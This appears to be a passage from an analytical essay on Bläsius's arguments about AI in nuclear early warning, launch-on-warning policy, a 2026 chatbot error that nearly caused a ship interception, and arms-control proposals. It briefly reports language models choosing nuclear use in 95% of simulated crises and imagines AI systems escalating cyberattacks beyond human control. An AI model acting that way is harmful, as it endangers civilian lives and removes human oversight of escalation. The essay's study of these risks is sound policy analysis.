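Many people in Germany demand that only humans decide whether to kill, and Bläsius and Siekmann want this to apply to early warning too. But they doubt that the person in charge would have a real choice. The software may base its assessment on hundreds of features, and it usually cannot give simple reasons that people can follow. Even if it listed the features, nobody could check them within minutes, so in most cases people can only believe what the system reports.

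However, people can doubt a result without checking how the software arrived at it. Petrov did not have to examine the software to find an attack with five missiles implausible. Officers can also look at another sensor or distrust the equipment, as many Soviet officers did. But if they cannot check the assessment, their decision depends heavily on what they already expect.

Messmer hopes that faster analysis will give leaders more time. Even a few extra minutes could be valuable, as Brzezinski's experience in 1980 suggests, though they would not be enough to check hundreds of features. Bläsius's only good answer is that governments may lose those minutes again as missiles become harder to detect.

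The AI Frontiers commentary raises a different objection, that political leaders would neither hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine nor blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. It argues that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to do either. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests by the Chinese armed forces for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

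That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will let AI launch nuclear weapons, but Bläsius's argument doesn't depend on anyone doing so. A president may have firm views on whether to retaliate, but has to rely on others to know whether missiles are in the air, and they may rely on software. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system may create false confidence in the information that leaders receive.

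AI Frontiers largely agrees with Bläsius on this. It describes AI as prone to errors, particularly in war, and says that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. It concludes that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, shows how this can happen. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulated in the American armed forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

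Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN learned from four people familiar with the episode, one of whom said it "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look trustworthy. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the intelligence more closely and found the error.

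In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. Nobody had let the chatbot make a decision. The people who acted on the report may not have realised how much of it came from AI, in which case a leader's distrust of AI would not have helped.

The incident also counts against the claim that people can only believe the machine, because officials checked the report and stopped the operation. But they had time to check it and could go back to the intelligence behind it, while officers assessing a missile alarm would have minutes. The incident also involved an intelligence report on a ship, and CNN's sources are anonymous, so we can't infer from it how often AI would mislead those officers.

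### When the information is correct

Bläsius is mainly concerned with false information. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that correct information can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation. More accurate AI would not prevent that interpretation.

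They also describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could shorten. Of the participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war, as did 27.6% of a separate group told that it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute this small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. When the participants later compared both strikes, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for one or the other rose to 40%.

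The experiment suggests that the choice of options on a list can influence a nuclear decision even when every figure on the list is correct. If software draws up such a list for a leader, checking the figures will not be enough to rule out this influence. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey rather than presidents, and the experiment involved neither AI nor an alarm.

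### People compared with machines

Bläsius and Siekmann accept that machines are needed for the sensor data, but they are less sure whether people or machines are better at judging whether an attack is plausible or what the political situation means. Machines can use far more data in the same time, but Bläsius and Siekmann thought in 2021 that people certainly still had better judgement.

In 2026 this is less certain. AI Frontiers says AI is better than people at analysis in various fields, and describes how American and Israeli forces used it in the war with Iran to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and assign targets for thousands of strikes. But it also mentions a King's College London study in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Those models were not assessing alarms, but the result suggests that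 great skill at analysis does not guarantee restraint.

Bläsius and Siekmann compare people and machines using two cases. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran attacked American positions in Iraq a few days later. Shortly afterwards, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. Bläsius and Siekmann think the crew made this mistake mainly because they expected an American attack. A machine might have done better, because the size of the radar signal was probably evidence against a cruise missile and it might have had time to check flight plans.

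This is plausible, but Iranian investigators also blamed a radar that the crew had failed to realign after moving it. The airliner therefore seemed to come from the wrong direction, and a machine would have received the same wrong data. A flight plan might have revealed the error if the machine had had access to it.

An American crew made a similar mistake in December 2024. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the ship fired at an American jet that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had launched several such missiles at the carrier group that day. Machines have made such mistakes too. Messmer cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved.

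In the other case, Petrov's, Bläsius and Siekmann think a machine might have done worse, because it would have relied on the data and had no fear of causing millions of deaths. Their English article of February 2021 says an AI system would have judged the attack more likely to be real and launched the counterattack. The German article from later that year says only that a machine would "möglicherweise" (possibly) have done so.

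The German version is better, because the outcome would have depended on how the machine was built. A program with a rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles would have classed the alarm as false, as Petrov did, and so might one that could analyse the satellite's pictures. But the programmers would have had to think of this beforehand. Bläsius and Siekmann write that nobody can foresee how the programmers' choice of features, or the data a machine learns from, will affect how it classifies a particular alarm. With people, the result may depend on who happens to be on duty and what state they are in.

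They conclude that neither people nor machines reliably make the better decision. Two cases, each relying on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, cannot establish this, and careful tests might well show that machines are better at judging some kinds of alarm. Even then, Bläsius would reject launch on warning, because a machine that is right more often than an officer can still be wrong, and nobody can recall the missiles.

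## What does he propose, and what stands in the way?

Bläsius's main demand is that the nuclear powers give up launch on warning. He and Siekmann write that humanity's survival must not depend on the decision of one person or one machine. They add that a reported mass attack would call for a mass response. A single mistake could then lead to a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet.

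Four of his other demands appear in bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, which repeats so much of the 2021 article that Bläsius is very probably its author. In April 2021 he also signed two open letters, one to the Social Democrats and one to the Greens, asking that Germany join the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. Darmstädter Signal's *Offene Briefe an SPD und Grüne* (2021) reprints both.

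| Demand | Where it appears | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic decision to use nuclear weapons | bidt | A machine's error could not launch missiles without a human order |
| No launch on warning, whoever decides | Bläsius and Siekmann | Leaders would wait for the impact, which never comes if the alarm is false |
| Agreements on alert status | bidt | If missiles take longer to launch, there is more time to find an error |
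| Fewer nuclear weapons | bidt | A mistaken war would do less damage |
| Shared early-warning information | bidt | Assessors could recognise some false alarms sooner |
| Trust and military crisis communication | bidt; Staack and colleagues | Assessors would be less inclined to believe an alarm, and could ask the other side |
| German membership of the ban treaty | Darmstädter Signal | American nuclear bombs would leave Germany |

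False alarms could become rarer only if states exchanged information, for example by announcing their rocket launches to each other. Even that can fail, as it did in 1995, when Norway announced a research rocket but the message never reached the Russian radar crew. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for early-warning data in Moscow, but it never opened.

The list mentions lower alert levels only briefly, though they may be the best answer to Bläsius's worry about leaders who will not wait. A promise not to launch on warning leaves the missiles ready to fire, so a frightened leader can break it. Storing the warheads away from the missiles would prevent him from launching within minutes. The usual objection is that both sides would want to put the warheads back in a crisis, and each might think the other was preparing to attack.

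### A human at the key

The rule that only people may decide is the most popular of these demands, but by Bläsius's own argument it achieves the least. If officers cannot check the software's assessment in the time they have, they may repeat its mistake in their own decision.

In *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht* ("The human at the key is not enough"), Fersen (2026) explains that the codes a missile crew checks show that an order is genuine, but not that the attack behind it is real. Even if every safeguard at the launch site worked, a president could believe a false report and give a valid order, and the crew could check it correctly and carry it out. Fersen wrote the essay for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a political circle that has Bläsius on its scientific advisory board.

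The rule is still worth having, since it rules out a launch that nobody ordered and gives someone a chance to doubt the alarm. But governments may have a reason to resist even this rule. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because an opponent may doubt that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat but would have less reason to doubt an automatic response.

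### Should a state ever launch on warning?

Defenders of launch on warning argue that even the possibility of it helps to prevent war. Missiles in silos cannot move, so an enemy who expected to destroy them on the ground, and perhaps kill the leadership as well, might be tempted to strike first in a severe crisis. The enemy would gain much less from such an attack if the missiles might already have been launched by the time its warheads arrived.

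Bläsius answers that a state with second-strike capability can retaliate anyway. This is a strong answer for the United States, because much of its arsenal is on submarines at sea. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says that the country keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it for a credible response. The answer is weaker for a country with few missiles and no submarines on patrol.

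A simple comparison shows what is at stake once an alarm has come in. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, L the extra loss from waiting if it is, and W the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if

q × L > (1 − q) × W

In the earlier crisis example, about 16% of alarms were real. Launching would then make sense only if waiting out a real attack were more than five times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. With a secure second strike, waiting would be nowhere near that bad.

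Defenders of launch on warning can reply that this comparison leaves out deterrence, because the policy is meant to prevent an attack. To be justified, it would have to prevent at least as many equally bad wars as it causes. The median risk that Barrett and colleagues estimated is 0.9% a year. If giving up launch on warning removed all of that risk, the policy would have to prevent about one war every 110 years that the threat of a second strike would not have prevented. At the low end of their interval, 0.02% a year, one every 5,000 years would be enough. Nobody knows well how many wars the policy would cause or prevent, but it is hard to see why missiles in silos would deter an attacker who was not deterred by missiles on submarines.

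But AI could weaken Bläsius's answer. Peace Magazine's *AI and War* repeats his arguments so closely that he probably wrote at least part of it. It cites a 2019 report in which the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that AI might help to track and attack previously invulnerable military positions. If these included submarines and mobile launchers, waiting would become more dangerous, and governments would have a better reason to launch early.

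His demands are also in some tension with each other. In the 2026 book he mentions Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could reportedly retaliate massively without human control under certain conditions. By most accounts, however, a small crew in a bunker would have given the final order, and only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on warning, because the retaliation will follow even if he is dead. Automating the second strike could therefore reduce the pressure to launch on warning, which Bläsius fears most, but he also rejects automatic nuclear decisions.

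His support for the ban treaty also fits awkwardly with his case for waiting, which depends on deterrence working. The letter to the Greens asks the German government to distance itself clearly from the concept of nuclear deterrence. He could consistently hold that states should get rid of the weapons, and should wait for as long as they have them. But the treaty would do little about false alarms in the meantime, because Germany does not decide whether anyone launches on warning, and the American weapons stationed there are bombs for aircraft.

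### General Milley's calls

The 2022 paper on Ukraine called for contact between Russian and American commanders, which would need the approval of both heads of state. Staack and colleagues cite Mark Milley as a model. They write that Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, averted the danger of an accidental nuclear conflict by talking to his Chinese counterpart during the transition from Trump to Biden.

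Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the calls in their book *Peril* (2021), and Milley confirmed them to the Senate that September. He called General Li Zuocheng on 30 October 2020 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and he assured Li that none was coming. They spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after the storming of the Capitol.

The first call came before the election, so only the second took place during the transition. More importantly, neither the book nor Milley's testimony describes a false alarm or an imminent nuclear launch. "Averted" is therefore too strong, though the calls probably did make a mistake less likely, since Chinese officers who don't expect an attack will find it easier to dismiss an alarm. The case also fits badly with the paper's own condition that heads of state approve. Milley testified that he had coordinated the calls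 with the defence secretaries' staff, but Trump complained that Milley had dealt with China behind his back.

The US and Russian militaries set up an emergency line within days of the paper's appearance, but Milley and his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, did not speak until May. Deepfakes could also make such contacts less trustworthy. The bidt entry warns that an attacker might use them to impersonate superiors in a conference about an alarm, and the same trick could work on a call between generals.

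### Arms race and "flash war"

In the 2026 book, Bläsius expects governments to go in the opposite direction, because no country can risk falling behind in AI and cyberspace. In the passages Marischka quotes, he expects automation to extend from kamikaze drones to unmanned submarines and aircraft with nuclear weapons. He also expects private companies that hope to profit to speed this up. Peace Magazine adds that states can develop such software in complete secrecy. Since no state knows what its opponents already have, all of them must make great efforts just to keep up.

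There is good evidence that the race has begun. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to bring AI into their conventional systems and their nuclear command systems (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026).

Bläsius also fears a "flash war" on the internet, in which one AI system carries out a cyberattack on somebody's orders, other systems notice and imitate it, and they are soon attacking each other with growing force. People would be too slow to stop them. He sees a similar danger between fully autonomous weapons, but cyberweapons add to it because, unlike missiles, they can be used any number of times. Groups or even individuals might start such a chain of attacks. A false alarm while it was under way would be the kind of coincidence he has always worried about.

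He grants that current systems may not be able to do this yet, but says they could be very soon. Part of that ability appeared within weeks. Marischka points to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that became known shortly after the book came out and finds security holes very quickly. For a flash war, the systems would also have to strike back without human approval, which governments can still refuse to allow.

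### How far he goes on superintelligence

Bläsius is more careful about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He calls predictions of it vague because they give only rough periods and leave open what would count as superintelligence. He also calls them uncertain because nobody can specify how probable they are. He gives no date or probability himself, but he does claim that superintelligence is not impossible and that it could contribute to human extinction.

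Bläsius argues that every step towards superintelligence brings great advantages, so there seems to be no reason to stop or slow down. At some level, a system might then be able to improve itself repeatedly and soon be far superior to people. This has become less speculative since he wrote it. Kimball quotes a warning by leading technologists in July 2026 that "they could be close to automating AI research". Readers who reject the chapter on superintelligence can still accept Bläsius's case against launch on warning, which does not depend on it.

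Marischka objects that the book deals only in passing with the enormous power and the ideology of private AI companies. It also quotes hardly anyone from social movements or from the often feminist social science research on technology. These omissions matter because Bläsius says that states can hardly control what private companies develop, and a reader will want to know who could. His own subject reached the public in 1983 because a mass movement took it up. The book calls for governments to change course, so it could have said more about how people might make them do it.

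### Can anyone verify an agreement on AI?

Bläsius doubts that arms control can slow military AI. People can copy software freely and send it encrypted across borders, and programs that learn keep changing. Inspectors can count aircraft, ships and nuclear weapons, as Peace Magazine says, but no state will let an opponent examine its military software, because the opponent might copy it. An examination could also take years, and by then the software would have changed.

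The same article nevertheless calls for global agreements to ban autonomous weapons and regulate AI. If the doubts it raises are justified, these agreements would depend largely on trust. They could still be useful, since countries have banned biological weapons without any system of inspections. But the Soviet Union signed that ban and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Bläsius may be too pessimistic about the largest AI models, which need data centres that are hard to hide, but a program that steers a drone doesn't need a data centre.

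Verification is much less of a problem for his nuclear demands. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads and check whether warheads are in storage. States can share early-warning data without revealing their software, and generals can telephone each other. The ban on automatic launch decisions is harder to verify, because a foreign inspector could not easily tell whether a computer waits for a human order. But a government has its own reasons not to let a faulty program start a nuclear war, whatever its opponents do.

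This is also true of launch on warning. Nobody can prove that a president will wait, but a state with a secure second strike becomes safer from its own mistakes by waiting, even if the other side does not do the same. So his most important demand does not need a treaty. The arms race is still an obstacle, because a government that fears for its submarines or command posts will not be convinced that it is safe to wait.

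### Where policy stands in late 2026

Governments have made the most progress on the human-decision rule. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026). The agreement is a political statement and is not binding. CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes a warning in a United Nations resolution, much like Bläsius's own, that malfunctions, misleading outputs and biases in AI systems could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

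In his book, Bläsius mentions a 2023 bill in the US Congress that would have forbidden federal spending on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed, but Congress put a weaker statement of policy into the defence act of December 2024. Under that policy, AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. None of these measures limits launch on warning.

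Arms control has deteriorated. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to Kimball, the Trump administration promised a new era of multilateral arms control and then failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. In October, *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems* (2026), an opinion piece on Common Dreams, a site Bläsius writes for, was still urging world leaders to find ways to discuss AI in weapons.

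The ban treaty had 94 signatories and 73 full members in October 2024 (Informationsstelle Militarisierung, 2024), but no nuclear power has joined. Germany sent observers to the members' conferences in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2025. According to the letters of 2021, 80% of Germans wanted their country to join.

Bläsius finds more agreement among experts than among governments. In July 2026 Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists issued an appeal from Rome. As Kimball describes it, they want governments to act now, with help from AI developers, to prevent a reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. Kimball had spoken that month at an assembly of Nobel laureates in nearby Castel Gandolfo, and his talk was published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In September he called human control necessary but insufficient, and proposed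 automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, regular reports by the armed forces on their use of AI, and independent audits. He also wants nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for a prompt nuclear counterattack, which is close to what Bläsius and Siekmann asked for in 2021.
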